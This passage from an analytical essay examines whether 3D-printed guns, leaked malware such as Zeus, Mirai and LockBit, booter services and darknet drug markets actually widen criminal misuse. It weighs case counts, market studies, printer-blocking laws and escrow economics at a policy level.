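The geography of cases supports the idea that people print guns as a substitute for conventional ones. All nine cases that Basra lists from 2019 to 2022 were in countries with fairly strict gun laws. David Pucino of the Giffords Law Center, which works to prevent gun violence, told NPR that within the United States, printed guns are spreading fastest in places with the strongest gun laws. Police in New York City, for instance, recovered 33 printed guns in 2023 and 123 in 2024. Britain accounts for nine of the 35 far-right incidents worldwide, though its prosecutors also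 use terrorism law against people who merely possess the files. In six of the nine British cases, suspects had tried to make a gun.

Most American criminals have little reason to print a gun. By Everytown's count, four large manufacturers made 55% of the crime guns police recovered in 2024. Half of the guns federal authorities traced between 2019 and 2023 had turned up at a crime scene within three years of their first sale, which suggests that buyers and traffickers quickly move new guns into criminal hands. The man who attacked a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, in 2022 had considered printing a part that would make his rifle fire automatically, but he dropped the idea. Basra points out that he could do what he wanted with legal guns.

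Attackers can also use weapons other than guns. Basra knew of no jihadist in Europe who had tried to make or acquire a printed gun by mid-2022. In *3D-Printed Warfare*, Elkind (2026) describes several later cases, including a former US National Guard member charged with trying to supply printed parts to al-Qaeda through an undercover agent. He still considers jihadists to be at an early stage with the technology. Jihadist propaganda continues to promote knives, vehicles and arson, which need no special equipment and are unlikely to arouse suspicion.

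Some people print guns they do not need, so substitution does not explain every case. In six of the 23 far-right cases where someone tried to make or obtain a printed gun, the suspects also had conventional firearms. The Halle attacker had one too. He used home-made weapons partly because he wanted others to copy him. Far-right groups often treat guns as symbols as well as weapons.

The price of printed guns suggests that skill still matters. An FGC-9 costs roughly $150 to $500 to make but sells illegally for about $1,500 to $3,000 in several places. Part of the markup is compensation for the risk of prison, but buyers could avoid it by printing their own guns, and many evidently prefer to pay someone who knows how. A 17-year-old British white nationalist who wanted to kill a friend tried to buy a printed gun from an undercover officer, and would have settled for a sawn-off shotgun.

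A few capable makers can therefore supply many people who lack the skill. Everytown reports that police found 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns and two printers in an 18-year-old's bedroom in San Jose, California. In New Zealand, police broke up an alleged group in Auckland that had four printers, two of them running when officers arrived. A detective there told the NZ Herald that with a printer, the material and a downloaded blueprint, "it is essentially that simple". Her description may fit an experienced group better than a beginner. In another New Zealand case, a man had a printer, many gun parts and a shopping list for more, but police found no complete gun.

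How much the skill requirement deters people from printing a gun depends on how hard it is to get another weapon. Printing can become more common when better designs make it easier or when stricter gun laws make the alternatives harder to get. The same file therefore provides little uplift to an American adult who can buy a gun in a shop, but may provide a lot to a teenager in Britain with no criminal contacts.

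### What gun kits show about skill

Mail-order gun kits help separate the effect of skill from that of motive. A typical kit contains an almost finished frame and other gun parts, so the buyer does only the last part of the work. American companies long sold these kits without serial numbers or background checks. A kit gun, like a printed gun, is hard to trace and available to people who could not pass a check, but it takes less skill to complete.

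Kits spread much further than printed guns. American police submitted about 1,600 privately made guns found in criminal cases to federal authorities in 2017 and, according to Lieb, nearly 27,500 in 2023. Some of the increase may reflect police submitting more of the guns they found. The federal figures include printed guns but don't count them separately. However, 20 large cities together found only a few hundred printed guns in 2024, so kits probably account for most of the total.

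The 17-fold increase over six years more likely came from kits that left people with less work to do than from growing demand for untraceable guns. Nothing suggests that the number of Americans who wanted one grew that much. The comparison with printing is imperfect, because kits also use reliable factory parts and companies could advertise them openly. But it suggests that a modest amount of remaining work can keep many people from using a free design.

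Printed accessories for ordinary guns fit this pattern. A "switch" is a small device, sometimes printed, that makes a semi-automatic pistol fire automatically. The rest of the gun is factory-made. In 2024, 28 cities told Everytown that they had recovered more than 1,100 switches for Glock pistols. Among 17 cities with five years of data, recoveries had increased sevenfold since 2020. One man in West Virginia sold more than 600 printed conversion devices for rifles, disguised as wall hooks, through his website.

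Kits are easier to restrict than files because somebody has to manufacture and ship them. Cities and campaigners sued the companies, and the federal government tightened its rules. Police recoveries of guns from Polymer80, the leading kit brand, fell by 43% between 2022 and 2024, according to Everytown Research's *Polymer 80 Ghost Guns Recovered by Law Enforcement in 43 US Cities*. The data come from police departments, but Everytown helped to lead the campaign and has an interest in crediting it. Recoveries of all crime guns were also falling, so Polymer80's would probably have declined somewhat anyway.

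Some people who would have bought a kit may have printed a gun instead, but California's figures suggest that this displacement has not cancelled the gains. *Newsom Signs 10-Bill Gun Safety Package, Citing State's No. 1 Ranking* (2026) reports that the number of "ghost guns" (guns without serial numbers) recovered there as crime guns fell by 17% in 2025, to 37% below its 2021 level. Printed guns normally lack serial numbers too, so they cannot have fully replaced the missing kits. The decline in ghost guns is not all due to action against kits, though, because gun crime was also falling in California. Police reported 19% fewer firearm homicides in 2025 than in 2024.

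### Does the growth refute the claim that misuse is marginal?

Printed guns still make up only around 1% of ordinary crime guns in the places with usable figures. Among right-wing extremists in Europe, however, nearly a fifth of the cases with a known method involved printing in some way.

The growth does refute the stronger claim that printed guns must stay rare because they are hard to make. In 2019, six years after the Liberator, there was almost no recorded misuse, and an observer might have concluded that the skill required was a permanent barrier. The FGC-9 appeared the next year. Recoveries of printed guns in the 20 American cities have since grown by nearly 80% a year on average. At that rate, these cities would recover about 3,300 printed guns in 2028, or close to a tenth of all their crime guns if the total stayed the same.

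Such a projection is only an illustration. Growth rates that start from 32 guns, or from two in New Zealand, usually fall as the numbers rise, and printing may stop spreading once it has reached the people who cannot easily get a better gun. But home-made guns can go from a rarity to a common police problem within a few years, as those built from kits already had.

The harm that printing adds is harder to estimate than its share of crime guns. Everytown found that total recoveries of crime guns declined while recoveries of printed guns increased. If most American offenders with a printed gun would otherwise have carried a conventional one, printing adds few shootings. These trends are consistent with this but don't prove it, because total recoveries might have fallen further without printing. Printing could add more harm in countries where the alternative is a knife or no weapon.

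### Printers that refuse to print guns

Governments cannot recall the design files, so two American states have moved to regulate the printers instead. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the first law of this kind on 27 May 2026 as part of the state budget. It will ban the sale of 3D printers in the state unless they have blocking technology, which is software that compares each design with a library of gun blueprints and refuses to print those that match.

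The rule has no effect yet. An expert group must first report on whether the technology is feasible, and a state agency then has to issue performance standards. The sales ban begins one year after that, according to Consumer Rights Wiki's *New York 3D printer blocking technology mandate*. Lieb gives 2029 as the earliest date, and the state can delay the ban further if the experts decide the technology is not ready.

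California's bill, AB 2047, also became law when Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 26 September 2026, but it is weaker than the original version. Earlier drafts would have set a 2029 date for a sales ban and made it a crime to disable the blocking software in order to make guns. CalMatters' *AB 2047* shows that legislators removed both provisions.

Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2047*, the sales ban depends on ASTM International, which publishes technical standards. From July 2027, California's Department of Justice must check every three months whether ASTM has published a standard for blocking technology. If it has, and the standard shows that blocking is feasible, the department has two years to write its own rules, and the ban starts a year after those appear. The department can stop checking if ASTM has published nothing by July 2029. The ban would start by mid-2030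 if the first check found such a standard, but could start as late as 2032 if the standard appeared just before the deadline.

Supporters think the technology is nearly ready. An employee of Physna, which makes software for comparing shapes, told Lieb this kind of search is mature and already in use. Manhattan District Attorney Alvin Bragg said the New York law could be a "complete game changer", according to ABC7 New York's *New law for New York aims to stop 3D printed ghost guns* (2026).

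Bill Decker, who chairs the Association of 3D Printing, supports both states' efforts but told Lieb that "it's not going to work". He expects criminals to alter their designs or print them elsewhere. *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement* (Stevenson, 2026) argues that software cannot reliably recognise gun parts because many have the same shapes as harmless objects. *Don't Repeat NY's 3D Printing Blunder* (Mir, 2026) objects to the New York rule as surveillance and censorship. Mir, who works for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, fears that the software will block ordinary pipes and wall hooks and expose people's private designs.

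Wrong refusals could be common even if the software is accurate, because so few people print guns. Suppose one print job in 100,000 is a gun part, and the software catches every gun part but also refuses one harmless job in 1,000. It would block about 100 harmless jobs for each gun part. Herley's fraudsters face the same problem when they look for a few good prospects among millions of strangers. Making the software more lenient would reduce wrong refusals but also let through more slightly altered gun designs.

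Blocking could still deter some people by restoring some of the skill requirement that better designs removed. A curious teenager may well give up if the printer blocks a file. A determined builder could look for a design that gets past the software, and once one skilled person publishes such a design, others can use it. Pauwels and Herbach note that manufacturers would have to keep updating their filters as new designs appear. People can also use older machines. *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law* (Morales, 2026) reports that the state's law exempts existing printers, and Decker estimates that there are already more than three million worldwide.

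## Packaged skill: malware kits and leaked code

Malicious software, or malware, can spare its user far more work than a gun kit, whose buyer still has to finish the gun, because anyone can run a copy of a program once an expert has written it. If skill were the main limit on cybercrime, a leak of professional criminals' code should let many beginners do what only experts could do before. The leaks of Zeus in 2011, Mirai in 2016 and LockBit in 2022 allow a rough test of this.

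### From tools to services

In the 1980s people thought of cybercriminals as highly skilled individuals. Researchers later described a small core of experts who wrote tools and a much larger crowd who used them. Collier, Clayton and colleagues argue in *Cybercrime is (often) boring* that this picture leaves out the shared infrastructure that much cybercrime now depends on. Customers increasingly rent a service that someone else keeps running, instead of buying a tool.

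Zeus, a program that steals from online bank accounts, appeared in 2007 and sold for several thousand dollars a copy. At first, buyers had to adapt it to the bank they wanted to attack and find their own way of infecting victims' computers, so it was of little use to anyone who could not do this.

Attacks that knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic have moved further towards being sold as a service. The protest movement Anonymous made them famous by asking volunteers to aim their own computers at a target. Later, sellers set up "booters", websites that carry out the attacks for a fee. Many customers were gamers who wanted to disconnect an opponent. Prices start at about $20 an attack (van Wegberg, 2020, *Outsourcing Cybercrime*), and some booters sell subscriptions with unlimited attacks.

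Renting out malware can earn more than selling it, as an invented example shows. Suppose a kit costs $3,000 and only 20 people can operate it. The seller earns $60,000 once, and any buyer can pass on copies. If 300 people would pay $50 a month for a service that needs no skill, the seller earns $180,000 a year, and the customers have no program to copy. But the service takes work every month. If one helper can look after 50 customers, the seller needs six helpers, and the service can grow only by finding more customers and more help.

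### Zeus: a leak that ended a product

Virus Bulletin's *Zeus source code leaked* (May 2011) reported that the malware's full source code had reached underground forums. It predicted that malware writers would develop the code further, which could make the threat bigger and more widespread.

Criminals did build on the leaked code. A later product called Floki Bot was largely the same code under a new name. Baker, Brumaghin and colleagues analysed it for the security group Talos and found only one major change, which none of the copies they saw in circulation used.

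The leak also destroyed the market for Zeus itself, since few people will pay thousands of dollars for something they can download for free. Sellers began charging a monthly fee to set up and maintain the program for customers who couldn't do so themselves. Hutchings and Clayton's *Configuring Zeus*, a study of four years of forum posts, found that criminals also shared, sold, stole and traded the files that adapt Zeus to particular banks. Writing these files still took some skill, and their complexity seems to have limited how many sites criminals attacked.

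Light Blue Touchpaper's *Configuring Zeus* (2017) dates the wide use of Zeus to between 2007 and about 2012, so the program faded soon after its code leaked and became free. The leak still had influence beyond Zeus itself, because programs based on the code continued under other names. People who already knew how to write or sell malware made those programs, and they probably gained more from the leak than beginners did.

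### Mirai: many copies, limited targets

Mirai infects internet-connected devices such as cameras, video recorders and home routers, many of which had factory passwords that their owners never changed. The infected devices form a botnet, a network that one operator can command to attack a target. In September 2016 Mirai flooded the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs with 35 times as much traffic as the average attack on that site. Mirai's author published its source code on 30 September.

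Three weeks after the Mirai code leaked, copycats used it in a newer botnet that attacked Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, and disrupted access to Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, identified 33 sets of control servers with no shared infrastructure, which suggests many separate operators. It recorded 15,194 attacks in the five months to the end of February 2017.

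The number of infected devices grew much less than the number of botnets. Antonakakis and colleagues estimated the number of infected devices by counting those that were searching for others to infect at the start of each hour. The count was between 200,000 and 300,000 in September 2016. It briefly reached 600,000 in late November, eight weeks after the release, when some operators found a way into a different group of home routers. By the end of February it had fallen to about 100,000.

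Other figures suggest a larger effect. Researchers at the network operator Level 3, quoted by the security company Pindrop, identified about 213,000 infected devices before the release and another 280,000 in new botnets afterwards. These totals seem to include every device found over time, whereas the hourly counts cover only those active at once. If one botnet loses devices while another gains the same number of new ones, the cumulative total rises even though the number under criminal control stays the same.

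The botnets were competing for the same devices. Mirai removes rival malware from a device, including other versions of Mirai, and then closes the route it used to get in. Operators also attacked each other, and 47 of the 484 control-server addresses were targets of Mirai attacks. If there are 250,000 devices to infect and each can serve only one operator, 33 equal botnets would have about 7,600 each, and a 34th would mostly take devices from the others.

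In practice, the botnets varied widely in size. By a rough indicator, the largest was more than six times as large as the fourth-largest. Technical improvement did not explain which botnets grew largest. The largest showed no sign of development in the samples that Antonakakis and colleagues collected, while another that changed rapidly ranked 19th of the 33.

But competition cannot explain why the total later fell. Some internet providers apparently cleaned up their networks, and infections at one Colombian provider dropped by 98.5%. Saturation can also end suddenly when offenders find new targets, as they did in November.

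Even a botnet with plenty of targets needs constant attention, because restarting a device removes the original Mirai. Griffioen, in *Examining mirai's battle over the internet of things*, used 7,500 decoy devices to study how such botnets spread. They turned out not to be self-sustaining, and would have died out if their operators had not kept adding devices. A disease behaves in the same way when each case causes fewer than one new case. If each infected device infects *R* others before it drops out, and the operator adds *s* devices in each round, the botnet settles at

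size = *s* / (1 − *R*)

With invented values of *R* = 0.8 and *s* = 1,000, that is 5,000 devices. If the operator stops, the botnet shrinks to 4,000 in the next round, then 3,200, and eventually disappears.

The published code has nevertheless stayed useful for a decade. *Tracking Mirai variants* (Liu and Wang, 2018) drew on more than 32,000 samples. *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware?* (Noroozian, Turcios Rodriguez and colleagues), whose data run to May 2020, still counted Mirai's variants among the dominant malware for IoT devices. New descendants appeared in 2026. *New Tengu botnet uses hardware watchdog for advanced persistence* (SC Media, 2026) describes one that is unusually hard to remove, and *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet 'Evooo1Bot' Turns Victims Into Proxies* (Poireault, 2026) describes another that relays internet traffic through victims' devices.

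### LockBit: a leak that left the business standing

LockBit, ransomware that locks victims' files until they pay, was already offered as a service before its code leaked. Its developers supplied it to partners, who broke into organisations and shared the proceeds with them. In September 2022 someone, apparently an aggrieved developer, published the builder, a program that produces ready-to-use copies of the ransomware. Other criminals, including a gang called Bl00dy, soon used it under their own names.

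After the leak, LockBit remained one of the most active ransomware gangs until police acted against it in February 2024, whereas the Zeus leak had ruined sales of Zeus. The leaked builder gave newcomers a working program, but they still had to get into an organisation's network, negotiate with the victim and collect the money. LockBit's partners had a functioning business around the program, so a free copy gave them little reason to leave.

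It is hard to say how many extra attacks the leak caused. Criminals could already rent similar ransomware from other gangs, so some users of the free builder would have attacked anyway. Investigators could also mistake an outsider's attack for one of LockBit's own.

### What criminals could buy

If the missing steps were also for sale, a beginner could assemble a whole crime from purchased parts. *Plug and Prey?* (van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues, 2018) tested this using data from eight anonymous online markets from 2011 to 2017. The researchers identified the components that profit-seeking cybercriminals need, used software to sort about 44,000 listings, and estimated sales from buyers' reviews.

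| Component | Listings | Estimated revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Cash-out, including stolen card details | 12,125 | $7,864,000 |
| Websites and access to servers | 664 | $286,000 |
| Email lists and spam services | 550 | $97,000 |
| Phone services and hacked phone accounts | 261 | $75,000 |
| Malware, mainly ransomware | 310 | $58,000 |
| Botnets and related services | 125 | $47,000 |
| Remote-access tools, exploits and malicious apps | 364 | $46,000 |
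| Hosting | 20 | $1,000 |
| Code that alters a bank's web pages | None found | – |
| Customer support for dealing with victims | None found | – |
| Malware that runs inside web pages | None found | – |

The revenue figures are low estimates because not every buyer leaves a review. The software also made some sorting errors, so the figures in the smaller rows are approximate.

Although cash-out brought in 93% of the revenue, beginners could not necessarily buy an easy solution to that step. Much of the category was stolen card details, which the buyer still had to turn into money. It also included tutorials, and van Wegberg and colleagues point out that selling someone a guide is not the same as doing the job for them.

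They explain the gaps with transaction cost economics, a theory of when businesses buy something rather than make it themselves. Anonymous markets suit standard products that strangers can buy once and use without further contact. Code that alters a bank's web pages has to fit that particular bank, and customer support requires a continuing relationship. Criminals are more likely to produce these within their own group or get them from someone they know.

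A component could be missing from these markets and still be obtainable. Forum users traded the files that adapt Zeus to particular banks, and van Wegberg and colleagues acknowledge that subscriptions and non-English offers were probably elsewhere. Their data are better evidence that components were hard to buy from a stranger than that they were unavailable.

They also put the trade in components at about $2 million in 2016, which was tiny compared with the crimes it was supposed to support. Ransomware alone earned over $1 billion that year, by an FBI estimate. They argue that if anyone could build such a business from purchased parts, its profits should have attracted many newcomers and the trade in parts should have grown much faster.

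Revenue is a poor measure of how much criminals use a component, though, because the median malware listing cost about $5 and the figures leave out people who downloaded leaked code for free. The number of sales is less sensitive to price, but it was also small. Buyers left only about 2,400 reviews for malware in six years, compared with 237,000 for cash-out.

Buyers also have to find a seller who will deliver. *Go See a Specialist?* (van Wegberg, Miedema and colleagues, 2020), a later study of these markets, found that the seller's characteristics predicted sales better than the product's did. A beginner who needs six components may have to find a reliable seller for each one.

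### The dull work behind a service

Running a service is often tedious. Collier and colleagues conducted eleven interviews with people who ran or maintained booters, and studied posts on criminal forums. Booter staff rent and configure servers, replace those that hosting companies shut down, deal with payment problems and help customers who don't understand the website. Few competent people are willing to manage the servers, and a booter can quickly lose its reputation when one of them leaves.

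The rewards are often poor. Forum moderators read large numbers of posts and complaints unpaid or for small sums, often around $20 a month. Booter work can pay better, and some people like that they can do it while playing games. But it brings little respect from other hackers, and many eventually lose interest. One forum user wrote, "I had a Mirai botnet but got bored n deleted it".

The interviewees were volunteers recruited through booters' own websites and chat channels, so they may not represent more secretive and better-paid criminals. Boredom is likely to limit cheap services more than lucrative ones, because groups such as ransomware gangs can afford to pay their staff more.

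To avoid this upkeep, newcomers often resell the capacity of an established booter. One provider told the researchers that 70% of its attack power came from other sites. A market with dozens of brands may therefore depend on a few suppliers, who are a control point.

Most of these jobs do not require great technical skill. Collier and Clayton describe a 17-year-old in Lincolnshire who copied a gift-voucher website, bought search advertisements for the copy and took £6,000 in a week. Police later found that the teenager's 197 PayPal accounts had received £323,000. Collier and Clayton consider the fraud quite ordinary, although the police and the judge both called it sophisticated. They argue that most people involved in cybercrime have the skills needed to run a small business, such as marketing and dealing with customers, and that very few can invent new attacks.

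Attacks look unsophisticated today partly because experts have already packaged the parts that require skill. Collier and Clayton note that beginners now routinely do things, such as using a botnet, that took substantial technical knowledge ten or twenty years ago. The evidence fits the view that packaging moves the limit from skill to labour, infrastructure and customers.

### Did packaging let in more offenders?

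When packaging replaces one limit on misuse with another, the new limit may be much higher. In the invented example, only 20 people could operate the kit, but 300 could use the service with the help of six assistants. Labour now limits the service, but there are 15 times as many offenders. Anyone who argues that packaging only replaced one limit with another has to show that the new one restricts misuse nearly as much.

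Collier and colleagues describe how attacks that knock websites offline grew from occasional attacks by small groups into a mass market whose customers need no technical skill. Misuse takes few steps because the customer only wants the target to go offline and has no stolen money to collect. Once a booter, a service that sells these attacks, has automated them, little stops a teenager with a grudge from buying one for $20. Most of these attacks are petty, but there are many more of them than before.

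Bank theft is different because a thief with packaged malware still has to cash out the stolen money. That was the bottleneck for the hypothetical gang that had more passwords than money mules. A free tool should therefore add the most harm when it removes the last difficult step, and whether it does so depends on what the offender wants as well as how good the tool is.

Newcomers with petty aims can still do great damage. Antonakakis and colleagues think the attack on Dyn was probably aimed at gaming services, including Sony's PlayStation network, and disrupted the other sites incidentally. The more people have access to a powerful botnet, the more likely one of them is to cause disruption on this scale by accident.

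Some newcomers also improve. Peterson (2015), in *GameOver Zeus Badguys And Backends*, describes a group that began as users of the Zeus kit and grew into an organised fraud ring that specialised in taking over companies' bank accounts. Estimates of the losses it caused start at around $100 million. The group had been active since at least 2009, so it got its start from the kit and did not need the leak. Most users of the kit probably never came close to this, but one group that solves the later steps can do more harm than thousands who never get past the first.

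## Trust and delivery: darknet drug markets

Anyone selling illegal goods has to find buyers, earn enough trust to make a sale, and deliver the product. A malware seller can send a copy in seconds, but a drug dealer has to get a physical product to each buyer. Darknet markets are websites that help with all three steps. Almost anyone with a computer can use them, and they have existed since Silk Road, the first successful one, opened in 2011. Yet they probably handle only about 1% of the world's illegal drug trade.

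### How a darknet market works

A darknet market, much like eBay, sells nothing itself and takes a commission from independent sellers. Soska and Christin (2015), in *Measuring the Longitudinal Evolution of the Online Anonymous Marketplace Ecosystem*, call these sites "risk management platforms" because each part of the site reduces a risk that drug buyers and sellers have long faced.

| Part | What it does | Old problem it reduces |
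|---|---|---|
| Anonymous network (Tor) | Hides the internet addresses of the site and its visitors from each other | Open advertising leads police to the dealer |
| Cryptocurrency | Moves money without a bank or a real name | Card and bank payments identify both sides |
| Escrow | The market holds the buyer's money until the drugs arrive | A stranger can take the money and send nothing |
| Ratings | Buyers publish a score and comments after a sale | Buyers cannot check a stranger's drugs or sue over bad ones |
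| Post | The seller mails a small, well-sealed package | Meeting in person risks violence and arrest |

*Traveling the Silk Road* (Christin, 2012) is based on copies of the Silk Road market's public pages, made almost daily for about six months. Of the 184,804 buyer ratings collected, 97.8% were four or five stars out of five. That share is less impressive beside a study of eBay, in which more than 99% of ratings were positive. Some Silk Road buyers paid sellers directly, outside escrow, and could not leave a rating. Christin suspects that most of the fraud happened in these sales.

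A seller can also exploit a good reputation. Silk Road let sellers ask for payment before delivery once they had made more than 35 sales and been active for over a month. In April 2012 the seller of one of the site's five most popular items cut its price by 20% just before a site-wide promotion. The seller then left abruptly, apparently without filling many of the prepaid orders.

New sellers have no reputation to exploit. Christin saw 1,239 sellers, but about 100 of them received 60% of the ratings, and half of all sellers left within about 100 days. Soska and Christin later found that the vast majority of sellers took in less than $10,000 in total during their 2013–2015 study. It was therefore easy to start selling, but few sellers built a large business. Some may have wanted only a little extra money, and others may have moved their regular customers to private listings that the researchers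 could not see.

The same system did not work for every product. In March 2012, Silk Road moved its weapons listings to a sister site, which closed that August, reportedly for lack of business.

### How large the trade is

Christin estimated Silk Road's sales in the first half of 2012 at $1.22 million a month, or nearly $15 million a year. By early 2013, according to Soska and Christin, Silk Road was selling about $300,000 a day, or more than $100 million a year. A 2015 estimate put sales across all darknet markets at $150–180 million a year. In *Darknet sales*, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) puts the 2025 figure at about $2.5 billion, most of it for drugs.

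These figures exaggerate the growth somewhat. The early researchers counted ratings, which miss some sales, and they mostly studied English-language sites. Recent estimates, which come from companies that trace cryptocurrency payments, include large Russian-language markets.

The tracing companies also disagree with each other. TRM Labs' *Category deep-dive* puts darknet market revenue at just over $1.7 billion in 2024, and the company's *2026 Crypto Crime Report* (2026) reports 20% growth in 2025, which implies about $2 billion. CybersecAsia's *US$2.6bn of crypto funds were poured into the Dark Web in 2025* (2026) reports a higher figure from an analytics firm. TRM's method does not cover Monero, a cryptocurrency much harder to trace. Transparency International U.S. (2026) describes private estimates of criminal cryptocurrency flows as "directional rather than definitive".

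The size of the whole drug trade is even less certain. Researchers cite UNODC's estimate of $321 billion at retail prices, which dates from 2005. The darknet's $2.5 billion is 0.8% of that, but the trade has probably grown. UN News' *Global drug use reaches record high as increasingly potent synthetic drugs spread* (2026) reports that 331 million people used drugs in 2024, more than ever before. The darknet share would be 0.4% if the trade is now worth twice the old estimate, or 1.6% if the old estimate was double the true value and the trade has not grown.

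The two figures also measure different things. UNODC sees signs that wholesale deals, which it defines as those over $1,000, now exceed retail sales on the darknet by value. Dealers resell those drugs at higher prices. If half of the $2.5 billion is wholesale and dealers double the price, the drugs would be worth $3.75 billion at retail, or 1.2% of the old estimate. UNODC's *What is the dark web?* gives a figure of 1.6%, but that is a share of criminal sales on the dark web, not of the drug trade.

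The share is small in all of these calculations, but it has grown a great deal from the 2015 estimate, which was about 0.05% of the same $321 billion.

### The last step to the customer

In principle, a darknet market could let a coca grower sell directly to a user in London, without smugglers or wholesalers. *Platform Criminalism* (Dittus, Wright and Graham, 2017) tested whether this was happening. The study used buyers' reviews to count about 1.4 million trades on four markets, which held about 80% of all listings in mid-2017. It then compared sellers' locations with where people produced and used each drug.

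Sellers in five countries (the United States, Britain, Germany, Australia and the Netherlands) made more than 70% of the trades, though these countries have 7% of the world's population. Countries where more people used cannabis or cocaine had more darknet sales of that drug, but producing more of it made no significant difference. Sales of opiates such as heroin were related to neither use nor production. The markets therefore seem to serve mainly as local shops. A British cocaine seller on the darknet probably still depends on the importers and smuggling routes that supply street dealers.

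This explains why the markets have not changed how people produce and smuggle drugs, but not why their share is small. The $321 billion is the retail value of drugs, so if the markets handled every retail sale, their share would be 100% even if smugglers carried on as before.

Dittus and colleagues also conclude that the markets mostly serve existing demand. If so, they add less harm than their sales suggest, because many customers would have bought drugs elsewhere. The evidence for this is weaker, however, because it shows that sellers are in countries where many people already use drugs, but not what their customers would have done without the markets. Drug use and production together explained only 19% of the variation between countries for cannabis and 33% for cocaine, so other factors must matter a lot.

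The growth of wholesale deals does not necessarily mean that producers now sell directly. A deal of just over $1,000 could be a small dealer in Manchester buying stock from a larger one in Birmingham.

### Trust without courts

Another possible explanation is that criminals cannot trust each other enough to trade on a large scale. In *The Cybercrime Industry*, Lusthaus (2025) asks how they manage to trade at all. He interviewed almost 250 police officers, security professionals and former cybercriminals in 20 countries. He studies cybercrime for profit, but drug buyers face the same difficulty because they deal with anonymous strangers and cannot call the police or threaten violence if something goes wrong.

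Two criminals who trade regularly have a reason to be honest, because future deals are worth more than a single theft. This works only between people who already know each other. Online forums extended it to strangers by keeping a public record of how each member behaved. Many also appoint arbitrators to settle disputes, offer escrow through a respected member (who typically charges 3–5%), and require existing members to vouch for new ones.

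The history of cybercrime suggests that these arrangements matter. In the 1990s cybercriminals met in chat rooms that kept no record of conversations, and most worked alone. Trade grew quickly after forums replaced the chat rooms around 2000. When police infiltrated some leading forums, many experienced members retreated into small groups of people they knew.

The arrangements often fail in individual cases. On the public pages of Darkode, an invitation-only forum for skilled hackers that closed in 2015, 12.5% of disputes ended with the forum banning the accused member and 9.4% with compensation. About 77% had no clear outcome. Lusthaus points out that ordinary courts also leave many cases unresolved, and that a public accusation can warn others even if nobody rules on it.

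Criminals can also put up with some cheating. One former offender advised anyone who got ripped off to "suck it up and carry on with your business". A drug buyer who loses one order in 20 effectively pays about 5% more for the rest. Street dealers also cheat their customers, so a darknet market only has to be about as reliable as street dealers are.

### Exit scams

Escrow protects buyers from dishonest sellers, but both must trust the market's operator. In an exit scam, the operator shuts the market and disappears with the money it holds. Lusthaus notes that escrow seems less reliable on drug markets, where exit scams are relatively common, than on cybercrime forums.

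In March 2015 the operators of Evolution, then one of the largest markets, took up to $12 million of their customers' bitcoins, according to NDARC's *Drugs & The Internet*. In March 2024 the operator of Incognito tried to extort money from its users. Abacus, which had become the largest market for Western customers, closed in an exit scam in July 2025.

Soska and Christin monitored 35 markets, 27 of which had closed. They suspected fraud by the operators in 14 of the closures. Police seized seven other markets, and the remaining six closed voluntarily.

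A simple calculation shows why operators are tempted. Suppose a market sells *V* dollars' worth of drugs a month, holds each payment for *t* months and charges a commission of *r*. At any time it holds *V* × *t* in escrow, and it earns *V* × *r* a month. Stealing the escrow therefore pays better than staying honest if the operator expects the market to last for fewer than

*t* / *r* months

Silk Road's average commission was about 7.4%. If payments stayed in escrow for half a month, an operator who expected the market to close within about seven months would make more by stealing the escrowed money than by continuing to collect commissions. This holds for a market of any size, because the escrow balance and the commissions are both proportional to monthly sales. The calculation ignores running costs, growth in sales and the chance of opening another market under a new name.

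Operators often have good reason to expect their market to close early. UNODC's *Darknet markets* reports that the average market between 2010 and 2023 lasted only 16 months. Fear of the police makes the problem worse, because an operator who expects to lose the market soon gains little by protecting its reputation.

Some cryptocurrency payments can require approval from any two of the buyer, the seller and the market, so that the operator cannot take the money alone. Evolution claimed to offer this, but its version did not work as intended and few people used it.

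Exit scams have not stopped the trade as a whole. Soska and Christin found that confidence recovered within two or three months of a major scam or police closure. Total sales reached a new high in autumn 2014, less than a year after the apparent theft of customers' money at Sheep Marketplace and a large theft from Silk Road 2.0. UNSW in Sydney monitored 17 markets in the year to January 2026, and 13 were still active at the end. Distrust may still keep casual buyers away, and TRM Labs blames exit scams and police action for holding back Western markets in 2024.

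### Russian-language markets

Russian-language markets are the best evidence that the share could be much larger. According to TRM Labs, they accounted for over 97% of darknet drug sales made in 2024 with bitcoin or on TRON, another cryptocurrency network. This figure overstates their lead because it leaves out Monero, and nearly half of the new markets that year accepted only Monero. Still, the four darknet markets that UNODC lists as the largest of 2025 all mainly serve Russian speakers.

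If the 97% applies to the whole $1.7 billion, Russian-language markets sold about $1.65 billion worth of drugs in 2024. Traceable sales on all other markets would then be about $50 million, less than half of Silk Road's annual rate in early 2013. Total spending on drugs in the countries the Russian-language markets serve is hard to estimate. If it were $16 billion, which is 5% of the old global estimate, these markets would have about a tenth of the trade there.

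These markets usually deliver by dead drop instead of by post. Somebody hides the drugs in a public place, and the buyer gets the location after paying. The buyer doesn't have to give an address or wait for a package. Many of the drugs are synthetics such as mephedrone, which local producers can make from cheap Chinese ingredients, so sellers depend less on long smuggling routes.

Trust is also stronger in Russian-language markets. Only four of about 20 closed in 2024, and TRM Labs says that operators who leave usually let customers withdraw their money first. It also says that operators of these markets face less threat from the police. This fits the calculation above, because an operator who expects to stay in business for years has more to lose by stealing.

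The software is much the same as in the West, so technology alone does not explain the difference in sales. Delivery, trust, policing and the choice of drugs all differ too, and it is impossible to say how much each contributes. Still, the comparison shows that a market's share can be small because of local conditions, which may change.

### Messaging apps

In the West, much of the online drug trade has moved to social media and messaging apps. UNODC reports signs that retail sales on these platforms now clearly exceed those on the dark web. It cites studies from countries including Denmark, Finland, Germany, New Zealand and Sweden, which suggest that sales on these platforms have kept growing while darknet sales levelled off or fell after 2020. The darknet's share of the drug trade is therefore a poor measure of how much the internet has changed drug dealing.

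Apps such as Telegram and Signal are easier to use than a darknet market, so dealers can reach customers who have little technical knowledge. Dealers also avoid the market's commission and the risk of an exit scam. But buyers usually give up escrow and a reliable record of ratings. The apps' popularity suggests that many buyers care more about convenience than these protections, particularly if they can meet a local dealer or get a recommendation from a friend.

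TRM Labs also traced payments to shops that individual drug sellers run outside the markets. These payments more than doubled, from $289 million in 2023 to over $600 million in 2024.

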